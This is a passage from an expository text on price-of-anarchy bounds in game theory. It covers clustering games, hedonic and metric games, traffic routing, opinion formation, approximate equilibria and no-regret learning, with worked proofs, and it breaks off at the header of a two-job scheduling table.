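Extra groups therefore help players who want to differ from their neighbours, because most groups contain few of those neighbours, but they give players who want to match more ways to end up apart. The matching game loses welfare only when players fail to coordinate, since putting everyone in one group is both optimal and an equilibrium. The optimum is also an equilibrium when players want to differ, because a player who gained by moving alone would also increase the total cut weight, which is already at its maximum. However, Gogoi (2026) shows in *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* that with three or more groups, a coalition can sometimes gain by moving together from an optimum.

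Some networks mix the two kinds of edge. In an opinion model, for example, people might want to agree with their friends and disagree with their rivals. With two groups, a player benefits from each edge in exactly one of them, so the guarantee is still 1/2 for any mixture. With k > 2 groups, Feldman and Friedler find that the guarantee is 1/k, the same as if all the edges were of the matching kind.

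### When some groups are closed to some players

Averaging uses all k inequalities, and each holds only if the player can join that group. Suppose two friends live in different regions. Phone provider a serves only the first friend's region, b serves only the second's, and c serves both. The friends want to use the same provider, and the edge between them has weight 1. If they choose a and b, both receive 0, and either would still receive 0 after moving to c alone. So (a, b) is an equilibrium with welfare 0, while (c, c) has welfare 2.

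The equilibrium guarantees no positive fraction of the optimum, so no proof can establish a positive bound. If all three providers were open to both friends, the first could have joined the second at b, and the inequality for that move would have ruled out (a, b). Kliemann and colleagues describe the same problem for any number of players, each with one private group and one common group, and trace it to 2014 work by Krzysztof Apt and others.

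This affects players who want to differ much less. A neighbour can be in at most one of any two groups, so a player's payoffs in the two groups add up to at least d_i. If every player has at least two groups to choose from, each player receives at least d_i/2 at an equilibrium, even if no two players have the same options. The guarantee falls only from (k − 1)/k to 1/2.

### Uneven averages

Radio interference often depends on how far apart two frequencies are, not only on whether they are equal. Kliemann and colleagues number the groups from 1 to k, and two players joined by an edge each receive f(|c − c'|) from it if they are in groups c and c'. They assume f is concave, so each further step of distance adds no more than the one before. A uniform average over the groups is no longer the best choice, so they allow an uneven one.

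Let f* be the highest value of f. Choose nonnegative weights a_1, ..., a_k such that, for every group p where a neighbour might be,

Σ_c a_c · f(|c − p|) ≥ f*.

Let A be the sum of the weights. At an equilibrium, Π_i(s) is at least player i's payoff in any group c. Multiplying each inequality by a_c and adding them gives A · Π_i(s) on the left. On the right, each neighbour contributes at least f*. So every player receives at least 1/A of the most it could receive, and adding over players shows that welfare is at least 1/A of its maximum.

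If the payoff is the distance, f(x) = x, it is enough to consider the two ends of the band. A neighbour at p is p − 1 steps from one end and k − p from the other. These distances add up to k − 1, the largest possible distance, so setting a_1 = a_k = 1 and all other weights to 0 gives a guarantee of 1/2. The uniform average gives only a little over 1/4 when k is large, because a neighbour in the middle of the band is about k/4 steps away on average.

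An example with four players around a square table shows that this 1/2 is also exact. Suppose k is odd, two players sitting opposite each other choose opposite ends of the band, and the other two choose the middle. Each player receives k − 1 in total, and no one can do better by changing their choice alone. If neighbours always chose opposite ends, each player would receive 2(k − 1).

The guarantee is also 1/2 for every other concave f that never falls, or that reaches its highest value at a distance of at most k/2. For the remaining concave functions, Kliemann and colleagues prove a guarantee of 1/3. They found the weights partly by computer search. For every k up to 100, the search found weights that would improve the guarantee from 1/3 to 2/5, but they had no general proof.

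### Counting edges instead of groups

A guarantee of 1/k is very weak when there are hundreds of groups. *Topological Price of Anarchy Bounds for Clustering Games on Networks* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2020) gives a bound for players who want to match their neighbours. This bound depends on the shape of the network rather than the number of groups. The proof uses a different deviation, in which a player joins the group of one of its neighbours.

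If player i moves to player j's group, it receives at least w_ij from that one edge. The same holds for player j, so at an equilibrium

w_ij ≤ min(Π_i(s), Π_j(s)) for every edge.

In the optimum, each edge contributes at most 2w_ij to welfare, so W(s*) is at most twice the sum of these minimums over all edges. We need to compare that sum with W(s), which is a sum over players. A player with many edges may appear in many of the minimums, so the comparison depends on how densely edges can cluster. Let ρ(G) be the maximum subgraph density of the network G, the largest ratio of edges to players over all sets of players, counting only the edges inside each set.

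Kleer and Schäfer complete the proof with linear programming, but there is also a direct way to see it. For any payoff level t, consider the players who receive at least t. An edge's minimum reaches t only if both of its ends are in this set, and the set has at most ρ(G) edges per player. Adding up over all levels t shows that the sum of the minimums is at most ρ(G) · W(s). Therefore

W(s) ≥ W(s*)/(2ρ(G)).

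The square table has four edges and four players, so ρ(G) = 1 and the bound is 1/2. The network for two teams of k players has k² edges and 2k players, so ρ(G) = k/2 and the bound is 1/k. Both bounds match those from averaging over groups, but on sparse networks the bound from ρ(G) can be much better. A network without cycles has fewer edges than players, so every equilibrium has more than half the optimal welfare, even with a thousand groups.

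Kleer and Schäfer's theorem is slightly more general, because players may also value some groups for their own sake. A player who moved to s*_i would receive at least the value it places on that group, so the total of these values in the optimum is at most W(s). This adds 1 to the denominator of the guarantee, which becomes 1/(1 + 2ρ(G)). A planar network, one that can be drawn on paper without crossing edges, has at most three edges per player, so the guarantee is at least 1/7.

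With such preferences, the bound is exact on every network for suitable weights and preferences. Suppose each player in the densest set has a private favourite group and a common group, each worth 1. Each edge inside the set gives 1 to both of its players when they share a group, and everything else is worth nothing. If all the players in the set choose their private favourites, each receives 1. No player gains by moving alone, since joining the common group or a neighbour would also give 1. If they all moved to the common group together, each edge inside the set would add 2 to the total, so the optimum is 1 + 2ρ(G) times the equilibrium total.

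In random networks, the guarantee depends heavily on density. If the average number of neighbours per player stays fixed as the network grows, the guaranteed fraction almost certainly stays above some positive constant. If instead every possible edge is present with a fixed probability, the worst-case loss almost certainly grows in proportion to the number of groups, even without preferences.

For networks that mix both kinds of edge, Kleer and Schäfer prove a guarantee of 1/(5 + 2ρ), where ρ counts only the matching edges. Adding edges between players who want to differ therefore does not worsen the bound. The 5 can be lowered to 3 because, by the argument about any two groups, the differing edges contribute at most 2W(s) to the optimum and own-group preferences contribute at most W(s).

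### Players who ignore small gains

People do not always bother to move for a small improvement. In 2025, Bilò, D’Ascenzo and colleagues, in *On the Performance of Mildly Greedy Players in k-Coloring Games*, asked how much this costs when players want to differ. Their players move only if it would multiply their payoff by more than 1 + ε, so a stable profile satisfies

(1 + ε) · Π_i(s) ≥ d_i − m_i(c) for every group c.

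They proved the bound with linear programming, but averaging gives it in a few lines. It helps to leave out the player's current group, for which there's no need to allow the factor 1 + ε. The weight in the other k − 1 groups is Π_i(s) in total, so the average of the right-hand side over those groups is d_i − Π_i(s)/(k − 1). Rearranging gives

Π_i(s) ≥ ((k − 1)/((k − 1)ε + k)) · d_i,

and the same fraction holds for welfare. For ε = 0, this is the earlier (k − 1)/k. With three groups and players who ignore gains of up to 10%, the guarantee falls only from 66.7% to 62.5%.

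Bilò and colleagues give examples that attain the bound for every k and ε. For k = 2, the example is the square table again, with weight 1 + ε on the edge inside each pair and weight 1 on the other two edges. Each player receives 1 and could get 1 + ε by switching, which is just too little to make it move. The cut edges weigh 2 in total, out of 4 + 2ε, a fraction of 1/(2 + ε).

Players who ignore small gains can also do better than players who take every gain, if they stop before reaching an equilibrium. Suppose each player gets one chance to move, in turn, from an arbitrary starting profile. With two groups, players who take every gain can end with an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal welfare. If they move only when moving more than doubles their payoff, they end with at least 1/3 of the optimum. With k ≥ 3 groups, even players who take every gain end with at least (k − 2)/k of the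 optimum, and this bound is tight.

### Payoffs averaged over the group

In the games so far, a stranger in the group does no harm to a player who wants to match. A stranger can lower a player's payoff if it depends on the average member, as when people want to live or work mostly among friends. In hedonic games, players care only about who is in their own group. *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj, 2018) studies a version in which each player receives the total weight of their edges inside the group divided by the number of other members, which is why the games are called "fractional". The n players can form up to n groups.

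The averaging argument fails when payoffs are divided by group size, because a player's payoffs over all the groups no longer have to add up to d_i. If a player's only friend is in a group with many strangers, the player might receive almost nothing in that group and nothing in any other.

A cruder deviation still gives a bound if no weights are negative. Let M_i be the largest weight on any of player i's edges. Player i can join the neighbour at the other end of that edge, and the resulting group has at most n − 1 other members, so at an equilibrium Π_i(s) ≥ M_i/(n − 1). In the optimum, player i's payoff is an average of weights that are at most M_i, so it cannot exceed M_i. Adding over players gives

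W(s) ≥ W(s*)/(n − 1).

This guarantee shrinks as the number of players grows, and no constant guarantee is possible, as the following example shows. Suppose an even number n of players form a path, with an edge of weight 1 between neighbours. If they are all in one group, each of the n − 1 edges adds 1/(n − 1) to the welfare of each of its two players, so the total welfare is 2. A player who left would be alone and receive nothing, so this is an equilibrium. If neighbours instead formed separate pairs, everyone would receive 1 and the total would be n. With 100 players, the equilibrium has 2% of the optimal welfare.

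In the path, the separate pairs are also an equilibrium, so the players could in principle avoid the loss. In a second example from Monaco and colleagues, every equilibrium has a large loss. One central player has an edge of weight 1 to a close friend and edges of some tiny weight to n − 2 acquaintances, who have no edges among themselves. The central player and the friend would be best off as a pair, with a total of 2. But an acquaintance who is not with the central player receives nothing, so all of them join the central player's group. The only equilibrium therefore has everyone in one group, with a total of barely more than 2/(n − 1). Even the best equilibrium has close to 1/(n − 1) of the optimum, so the crude bound cannot be improved by more than a vanishing amount.

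Averaging can also keep best replies from reaching an equilibrium. Monaco and colleagues describe a network of eight players, with all weights equal to 1, in which a sequence of twelve best replies returns to its starting point. If no weights are negative, having everyone in one group is still an equilibrium, because anyone who left would be alone. If some weights are negative, there may be no pure equilibrium.

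### Distances on a line

In the last variant, players have costs. De la Haye, Soheil and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line*, give the example of runners who want to train with others of similar pace. Each player has a fixed number, such as a pace, and there are at most k groups because the number of coaches is limited. A player's cost is its average distance to the other members of its group, its largest distance to any of them, or the fraction of them further away than some threshold. For all three costs, the price of anarchy is unbounded in almost every case.

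The simplest example has eight runners and two groups, with the largest distance as the cost. Four runners have the value 0 and four have the value 10. If each group has two runners of each kind, everyone has a cost of 10, and switching groups would not change it. This is an equilibrium, but the optimum separates the two kinds and has a total cost of zero, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is not finite. In the smoothness inequality, the optimal cost term on the right-hand side is zero and the mixed sum on the left equals C(s), so μ would have to be at least 1, which the summation argument does not allow.

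When each runner's cost is the average distance to the others in the group, three groups are enough for an equilibrium to have a positive total cost while the optimum has a total cost of 0. Let four runners have the value 0, two the value 6 and two the value 10. Suppose the runners at 0 form two pairs and the other four share the third group. The runners at 0 cannot improve, since their average distance is already 0. The runners at 6 and at 10 each have an average distance of 8/3, which would rise to 6 or 10 respectively if one of them joined a pair at 0. This is therefore an equilibrium, with a total cost of about 10.7. The optimum puts all the runners at 0 in one group, those at 6 in another and those at 10 in the third.

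As with the two drivers, the ratio depends on whether we count costs or payoffs. If each runner receives a payoff of 10 minus their cost, the optimal welfare is 80 in both examples. The three-group equilibrium has welfare of about 69.3, or 87% of the optimum, so its infinite cost ratio comes mainly from dividing by zero. In the two-group example, everyone's payoff at equilibrium is 0, and the equilibrium is as bad as it can be on either scale.

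De la Haye and colleagues find one exception, for average distance with exactly two groups and players who are content to be alone. In this case, if the optimum has zero cost, every equilibrium does too. If the optimum has a positive cost, the ratio is finite but can still grow at least in proportion to the number of players. The exception disappears if being alone is the worst outcome for everyone. Putting all the players in one group is then an equilibrium whatever their values are, because no one will leave to be alone.

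## Continuous choices: adding up marginal conditions

The proof of the 5/2 bound counts x_e + 1 users on a road when a driver switches to it, instead of x_e, because one more driver increases the delay when there are only a few. On a busy motorway, one more car makes almost no difference. If we treat traffic as a continuous flow, the extra 1 disappears and the bound improves. Something similar happens whenever players can change their choices by small amounts, because we can then add up equilibrium conditions for small changes instead of whole changes of strategy.

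### Traffic as a flow

In nonatomic routing, infinitely many drivers each control a negligible share of the traffic. Let f_e be the amount of traffic on road e and c_e(f_e) the delay there, which never falls as traffic grows. The social cost is C(f) = Σ_e f_e c_e(f_e). A flow is an equilibrium if every driver's route is at least as fast as any other route between the same two places.

Let f* be an optimal flow, and freeze all delays at their equilibrium values. Under these delays every driver is already on a fastest route, so the drivers with a given start and destination would spend at least as much time in total on the routes they have in f*. Adding over all such groups gives Σ_e f_e c_e(f_e) ≤ Σ_e f*_e c_e(f_e), or

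Σ_e c_e(f_e)(f_e − f*_e) ≤ 0.

Cheng and Jiang (2026) spell out this step in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* and call it folklore.

For affine delays c_e(x) = a_e x + b_e, the mixed term f*_e c_e(f_e) contains the product a_e f*_e f_e. Since (f*_e − f_e/2)² is never negative, f*_e f_e ≤ (f*_e)² + f_e²/4, and therefore

f*_e c_e(f_e) ≤ f*_e c_e(f*_e) + (1/4) f_e c_e(f_e).

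Summing over roads gives C(f) ≤ C(f*) + C(f)/4, so the price of anarchy is at most 4/3.

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. One unit of traffic can use a wide road that always takes 1 hour or a narrow road that takes x hours when it carries x units. At equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road, and the total travel time is 1. The optimum sends half the traffic each way, for a total of 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/4, so the ratio is exactly 4/3. Both roads take 1 hour at equilibrium, so the summed condition is 1 · (1 − 1/2) + 1 · (0 − 1/2) = 0. The square is also zero because the optimum puts half the equilibrium traffic on the narrow road.

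Dietrich Braess's 1968 network reaches the same ratio. Two routes each consist of a narrow road and a wide road, in opposite orders. Traffic splits evenly between them, and the travel time is 1.5. If a link with no travel time is added from the end of one narrow road to the start of the other, everyone takes both narrow roads and the travel time rises to 2. Hoefer points out in *Prices of Anarchy and Stability* that removing this link would help every driver.

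All equilibria of a nonatomic routing game have the same social cost, so the best and worst equilibria give the same ratio to the optimum. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) proves that with affine delays, the worst ratio for n individual drivers approaches the nonatomic value of 4/3 as n grows, provided the optimal social cost grows in proportion to n. In the nonatomic model, the exact worst ratio for polynomial delays of degree d with nonnegative coefficients is 1/(1 − d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d)), which is about 1.63 for d = 2 and 2.15 for d = 4, and grows without limit as d increases.

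Even with no limit on how steeply delays rise, the sum gives a guarantee if the optimum has to carry more traffic. Let g be any flow that carries 1 + r times as much traffic between every two places. With delays fixed at their equilibrium values, the total travel time of g would be at least (1 + r)C(f). On each road, g_e c_e(f_e) is at most g_e c_e(g_e) if g_e ≥ f_e, and at most f_e c_e(f_e) otherwise, so it never exceeds the sum of the two. Adding over all roads gives (1 + r)C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f), so C(f) ≤ C(g)/r. With r = 1, selfish drivers spend no more time in total than an ideal planner would need for twice the traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos first proved this case, and Nguyen (2017) gives the version for general r in *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality*. The constants here are λ = 1 and μ = 1, which would give no bound without the extra traffic.

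### Companies that split their traffic

A freight company with many lorries is neither a single driver nor a crowd. It can divide its traffic among several routes, and it cares about the delays its own lorries cause each other. In a splittable congestion game, player i sends an amount x_{i,e} along road e, the total there is x_e, and the player's cost is C_i(x) = Σ_e x_{i,e} c_e(x_e). A little more traffic on road e raises this cost at the rate

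c_e(x_e) + x_{i,e} c_e′(x_e).

The second term is the extra delay to the company's own lorries already on that road.

Write x for the equilibrium and y for the optimum. Player i could shift a tiny fraction of its traffic from its routes in x towards its routes in y. At an equilibrium this cannot lower its cost, so

∇_i C_i(x) · (y_i − x_i) ≥ 0,

where ∇_i C_i(x) is the list of player i's marginal costs. Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, built a version of the smoothness argument on these conditions. A game is locally (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two profiles x and y,

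Σ_i ∇_i C_i(x) · (y_i − x_i) ≤ λ · C(y) − (1 − μ) · C(x).

At an equilibrium the left-hand side is at least 0, which gives C(x) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(y) as before.

Once we subtract C(x) from both sides, ordinary smoothness has the same right-hand side as the local condition, but its left-hand side has the full change in each player's cost from moving to y_i. If costs are convex in a player's own choice, the slope never decreases along the move, so the full change is at least what the initial slope predicts. The local condition is therefore easier to satisfy, and its best constants are at least as good.

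With affine delays the difference is large. On a road with delay ax + b, leaving out the index e, the local condition amounts to

y(ax + b) + a Σ_i x_i(y_i − x_i) ≤ λ · y(ay + b) + μ · x(ax + b).

Each product x_i(y_i − x_i) is at most y_i²/4, so their sum is at most y²/4. Also, xy + y²/4 ≤ y² + x²/3, because the difference between the two sides is (3y − 2x)²/12. The condition therefore holds with λ = 1 and μ = 1/3, so the price of anarchy is at most 3/2, and this bound is exact. If each player instead makes the whole move from x_i to y_i, the sum in the middle becomes a Σ_i y_i(y_i − x_i), which can be as large as ay². The best bound is then about 2.618, the same as for players of different sizes who cannot split their traffic.

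On Pigou's roads, large players do better than a crowd. If k equal companies share the traffic, each sends 1/(k + 1) along the narrow road. A single company reaches the optimum, two come within 4% of it, and the ratio approaches 4/3 only as k grows. But the worst-case ratio over all networks is 3/2, which is higher than for a crowd. The inequalities are tightest when the optimum gives one company a road to itself. At equilibrium, that company moves half its traffic elsewhere to reduce congestion for the other half, and other players send twice the amount it moved onto the road.

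The local guarantee covers pure, mixed and correlated equilibria, but not automatically coarse correlated ones, where a player must commit to a fixed strategy before hearing any advice. A small shift from x_i towards y_i depends on x_i, so a player can plan it only after learning x_i. Roughgarden and Schoppmann left open whether the bounds still hold for coarse correlated equilibria. Nguyen answers that they do in splittable congestion games, for a large class of delay functions, and *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) builds on that extension.

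Suppose the delay on each road e is affine in its load x_e, with slope a_e ≥ 0. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by committing to its own average split. Adding these conditions over all players gives Σ_e a_e Var(x_e) ≤ 0, so the load is constant on every road with a_e > 0. The average profile is therefore a pure equilibrium with the same total cost.

### Opinions that pull on each other

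Continuous choices need not involve traffic. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, consider people in a social network who each hold a private opinion t_i, a number such as a position on a political scale, and express an opinion x_i that may differ from it. Person i's cost is

C_i(x) = (x_i − t_i)² + Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)²,

where w_ij ≥ 0 measures how much i cares about agreeing with j. The best reply is a weighted average of one's private opinion and the opinions that others express, and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

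Suppose three people stand in a line with private opinions 0, 1/2 and 1, and each link has weight 1. At equilibrium they express 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, at a total cost of 3/8. Expressing 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 would minimize the total cost, at 1/3. The two outer people don't move far enough towards the middle because they ignore the discomfort their distance causes the middle person. The ratio of equilibrium cost to minimum cost is 9/8, and Bindel and colleagues proved that it is never higher in a network with symmetric weights.

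Their proof uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network. We can also get the bound by adding marginal conditions. At equilibrium every derivative is zero, so Σ_i ∇_i C_i(x)(y_i − x_i) = 0. A private-opinion term contributes 2p(q − p) to this sum, where p = x_i − t_i and q = y_i − t_i. For a link, the contributions of its two ends combine into 2w_ij · p(q − p), where now p = x_i − x_j and q = y_i − y_j. The social cost counts each link twice, once for each end, so with λ = 3/4 and 1 − μ = 2/3 we need

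2p(q − p) ≤ (3/4)q² − (2/3)p² for private opinions, and

p(q − p) ≤ (3/4)q² − (2/3)p² for links.

The gaps between the two sides are (3q − 4p)²/12 and (3q − 2p)²/12, so both inequalities hold, and the ratio is at most (3/4)/(2/3) = 9/8. In the three-person example, an outer person has p = 1/4 and q = 1/3 for the private opinion, and p = 1/4 and q = 1/6 for the link (ignoring signs), so both gaps are zero.

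Considering moves all the way to the optimal choice can fail to give any bound here. Suppose two people with private opinion 0 have a link of weight w. The optimum is for both to express 0, at no cost. If both express 1, the total cost is 2, but moving alone to 0 would cost either of them w, so ordinary smoothness requires 2w ≤ 2μ. Once w reaches 1, μ must be at least 1 and the argument fails. A small step towards 0 avoids this problem because the two people's marginal costs from disagreeing cancel when added.

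The argument requires symmetric weights. In one of Bindel and colleagues' examples, n − 1 people with private opinion 0 all listen to a leader with opinion 1, who listens to nobody. Each follower settles at 1/2, for a total cost of (n − 1)/2, although the total would be 1 if the leader expressed 0. The leader's marginal condition does not include the followers' costs, so nothing in the sum can offset them. If the leader listens to one follower, with weight 1, the leader moves to 2/3 and the followers to 1/3, and each follower's disagreement cost falls from 1/2 to 2/9.

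*How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2025) covers people who hold opinions on several related topics at once. Each opinion is a list of numbers, and one person's view on one topic can affect another person's view on a different topic. The paper extends a summation proof that Bhawalkar, Gollapudi and Munagala gave in 2013 for single-number opinions. With quadratic costs and symmetric influence, the exact bound remains 9/8 for any number of topics. It also stays the same if people form groups that each minimise their members' combined cost.

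Banihashem and colleagues also vary how quickly the cost of disagreement grows. If the cost is a power α > 1 of the distance between opinions, the worst ratio falls as α rises, from 1.125 at α = 2 to about 1.093 at α = 3, and levels off at 2/(e ln 2), about 1.061. They prove that no differentiable convex cost function, apart from a constant one, has a lower worst case. Without convexity, the loss can be unbounded.

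### Drivers who accept a slightly slower route

Drivers rarely know exact travel times, and many will follow a navigation app onto a route slightly slower than the fastest. Cheng and Jiang ask how much this tolerance can change total travel time. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, every driver's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest one available.

A small tolerance can have a large effect. If ten copies of Pigou's two roads are joined end to end, everyone at the exact equilibrium takes the narrow road in each copy and needs 10 hours. Suppose instead that the drivers split into ten equal groups, and each group takes the wide road in a different copy and the narrow road in the other nine. Every narrow road then carries 0.9 units, and each driver needs 9 · 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. Taking only narrow roads would need 9 hours, so every driver's route is about 1% slower than the fastest,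 yet it takes 9% less time than at the exact equilibrium.

Two summed conditions determine how far this can go. Let f be an exact equilibrium and g an approximate one, and choose units in which C(f) = 1. Let T be the time the drivers in f would save if they kept their routes but had the delays of g, so that their total would be 1 − T. The summed condition for g is then

C(g) ≤ (1 + ε)(1 − T).

For affine delays, the summed condition for f gives C(g) − (1 − T) ≥ Σ_e a_e(f_e − g_e)². Since T = Σ_e a_e f_e(f_e − g_e), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes the sum of squares at least T². Together,

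1 − T + T² ≤ C(g) ≤ (1 + ε)(1 − T).

Comparing the outer terms gives T² ≤ ε(1 − T), so T cannot be much more than √ε. With ε = 1/90, T is at most 0.1 and C(g) is at least 0.91, and both bounds hold with equality in the chain of ten. The left-hand inequality holds for every flow g, and 1 − T + T² is at least 3/4, so we also recover the 4/3 bound.

Cheng and Jiang prove that the same tolerance can also raise the cost, by a factor of at most 1/(1 − √(ε/(1 + ε))) for affine delays and ε up to 1/3. If drivers tolerate routes 1% slower than the fastest, total travel time can be up to 8.6% lower or 11% higher than at an exact equilibrium. Both limits are tight, and neither depends on the number of roads or of groups of drivers. For polynomial delays of degree d and small ε, the largest changes in either direction are about √(dε).

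The bounds also depend on the shape of the network. Series-parallel networks are built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, which rules out Braess's link. If no route has more than h roads and all drivers share a start and a destination, the largest saving on such a network is about hε, and the largest increase is ε. With h = 3, affine delays and a tolerance of 0.1%, the saving is at most 0.3%, compared with 3% for general congestion games. Networks like Braess's allow changes of order √ε even when no route has more than three roads. The worst-case price of anarchy is the same for both kinds of network, because Pigou's two parallel roads, which form a series-parallel network, already attain it.

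## Which outcomes the summed inequality covers

Drivers who accept a slightly slower route are not at an equilibrium, yet summed conditions still bound their total travel time. The three-line proof is flexible in the same way, because it uses very little of what an equilibrium provides. After its second line, all that remains of the equilibrium condition is a single inequality:

Σ_i C_i(s) ≤ Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_-i).

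In a (λ, μ)-smooth game, any profile that satisfies the summed inequality has a total cost of at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Adding the players' conditions together discards all information about individual players, but it lets the bound cover many more outcomes.

### From single profiles to distributions

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, committing to the fixed strategy s*_i does not lower any player's average cost, so E[C_i(s)] ≤ E[C_i(s*_i, s_-i)] for every player. Adding these inequalities and applying smoothness to each possible s gives

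E[C(s)] ≤ E[Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_-i)] ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · E[C(s)],

and therefore E[C(s)] ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*). Roughgarden calls this the extension theorem. The bound of 5/2 for affine congestion games thus holds for mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria as well as pure ones, and so does the guarantee of half the optimal welfare in valid utility games. The theorem also explains why researchers could prove useful bounds for games that sometimes have no pure equilibrium: their proofs were never specifically about pure equilibria.

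The proof works because s*_i does not depend on s. Kleer and Schäfer's bound for players who want to match uses a deviation that does depend on s, in which a player joins a neighbour's current group. For two friends, the bound guarantees optimal welfare at every pure equilibrium. But if each friend picks one of k groups uniformly at random, they meet with probability 1/k. Neither can improve on that by committing to a group, and neither can deviate to the other's group without knowing which one it is. This is therefore a mixed equilibrium with 1/k of the optimal welfare.

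Some deviations, such as the small shifts of traffic in splittable congestion games, fall between these cases. They depend on a player's own strategy s_i but not on anyone else's. Roughgarden cites a result of Syrgkanis and Tardos that bounds from such deviations hold for all correlated equilibria.

### Players who learn

A coarse correlated equilibrium need not involve a mediator. If the same players play a game for T rounds, their strategy profiles form a distribution in which each round has probability 1/T. A player's regret is its average cost per round minus the average cost of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, given what the others did. A learning rule is "no-regret" if regret tends to zero or below as T grows. One such rule keeps a weight for each strategy, lowers the weights of strategies that would have been costly, and chooses a strategy at random in proportion to the weights.

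Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, proposed defining selfish behaviour as low-regret play instead of equilibrium play. Their "price of total anarchy" is the worst ratio of the average social cost of such play to the optimal social cost. Players at a Nash equilibrium have no regret, so this ratio is at least as large as the price of anarchy.

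For smooth games it is no worse than the smoothness bound, and the sum also shows how much any remaining regret matters. If R_i is player i's regret after T rounds, adding over players and rounds gives

average cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*) + (R_1 + ... + R_k)/(1 − μ).

In an affine congestion game, the average total cost is at most 5/2 of the optimum plus 3/2 of the total regret. Suppose ten drivers have a minimum total travel time of 40 hours per day, and each has a regret of 0.2 hours per day. Their total travel time then averages at most 100 + 3 = 103 hours per day. The total can be higher on individual days, and the bound holds even if the drivers' choices never converge.

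Blum and colleagues found that the guarantee for valid utility games holds even if some players behave arbitrarily. Let R be the set of firms with no regret, and let s* be the best these firms could do if the others had no shops. For simplicity, take a single profile s in which no firm in R gains by switching to s*_i. Then

W(s) ≥ Σ_{i in R} Π_i(s) ≥ Σ_{i in R} Π_i(s*_i, s_-i) ≥ W(s*) − W(s).

Welfare is at least half of what the firms in R could achieve alone, because extra shops never lower the total value. Congestion games have no equally simple result, since drivers who behave arbitrarily can fill the roads that other drivers need.

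Low regret also protects players better than always making the best reply to the current profile. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta gave an n-player valid utility game in which best replies cycle through outcomes with about 1/n of the optimal welfare. Blum and colleagues point out that each player's average payoff in this example tends to zero as n grows, although each could guarantee itself a payoff of 1 in every round.

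Learners who react too strongly can also fail to reach low regret. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved that standard learning rules with large steps can produce an average cost of 2^p times the optimum in nonatomic routing with delays of degree p, whereas the price of anarchy grows only in proportion to p/ln p. For an example of the factor 2^p, suppose one unit of traffic has two identical roads with delay x^p, and all of it takes the same road each day and switches to the other the next. Everyone has a delay of 1 each day, compared with (1/2)^p if the traffic split evenly. A driver who stayed on one road would find it almost empty every other day, so everyone has a regret of about 1/2. The extension theorem does not apply to this play, and a designer who relies on the theorem has to check that regret becomes small.

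### The exact reach of the sum

The proof of the extension theorem never needs each player's regret to be zero or less. It only needs the total over players to be, and only for the deviations to s*_i. Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, proved that this is exactly how far smoothness bounds reach. For a given optimal profile s*, the best bound that smoothness can give equals the worst expected cost, relative to the optimum, over all distributions with

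E[C(s)] ≤ E[Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_-i)].

Such a distribution is called an average coarse correlated equilibrium. Some players may have positive regret, as long as the others would together lose at least as much by switching as these players would gain.

The proof rewrites the smoothness inequality. Let D(s) = Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_-i), so that C(s) − D(s) is the total regret towards s* in profile s. Smoothness requires D(s) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s). Rearranging and dividing by 1 − μ gives

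C(s) ≤ r · C(s*) + z · (C(s) − D(s)), with r = λ/(1 − μ) and z = 1/(1 − μ).

The best smoothness bound is the smallest r for which some z satisfies this inequality at every profile. Finding it is a linear program, because r and z are the only unknowns and each profile gives one linear constraint.

The dual of this linear program gives each profile s a weight σ(s) ≥ 0, and the weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. It maximises E[C(s)]/C(s*) subject to E[C(s) − D(s)] ≤ 0, which is the condition for an average coarse correlated equilibrium. Averaging the original program's constraints over any such distribution makes the term with z zero or negative, which leaves E[C(s)] ≤ r · C(s*). By linear programming duality, the two programs have the same optimal value, so the expected cost of some average coarse correlated equilibrium equals the best bound that smoothness can prove.

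Cleverer algebra therefore cannot improve a bound that uses only the total. But a proof can give each player its own multiplier z_i:

C(s) ≤ r · C(s*) + Σ_i z_i · (C_i(s) − C_i(s*_i, s_-i)) for every s.

The dual then has a separate condition for each player, requiring that player's average regret towards s*_i to be at most zero. Every coarse correlated equilibrium still satisfies these conditions, but one player's losses can no longer offset another's regret. The same method works for any equilibrium concept defined by linear inequalities on distributions. For correlated equilibria, it needs one multiplier for each combination of player, recommended strategy and alternative strategy.

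Nguyen applies duality to a linear program that describes the search for the lowest-cost profile, and he uses the costs at equilibrium to construct a solution to the dual. One of the dual constraints is the smoothness inequality. Nadav and Roughgarden instead put the equilibrium conditions themselves into their linear program. Their method therefore suits equilibria that are distributions, but it cannot single out the pure ones.

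### Two jobs on two machines

Nadav and Roughgarden illustrate the difference with two jobs, a heavy one with load 2 and a light one with load 1. Machine A takes 1, 2 or 3 hours for a load of 1, 2 or 3, and machine B takes 1, 2 or 4 hours. (Their version adds a tiny amount to B's time for a load of 1, omitted here.) Each job's time is the full time its machine runs. In s*, the heavy job is on A and the light job is on B, for a total of 3 hours. The last three columns show how much time each job would save by moving alone to its machine in s*, and the sum of these savings.

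| Heavy job | Light job | Heavy job's time | Light job's time | Total time | Heavy job's regret | Light job's regret | Total regret |
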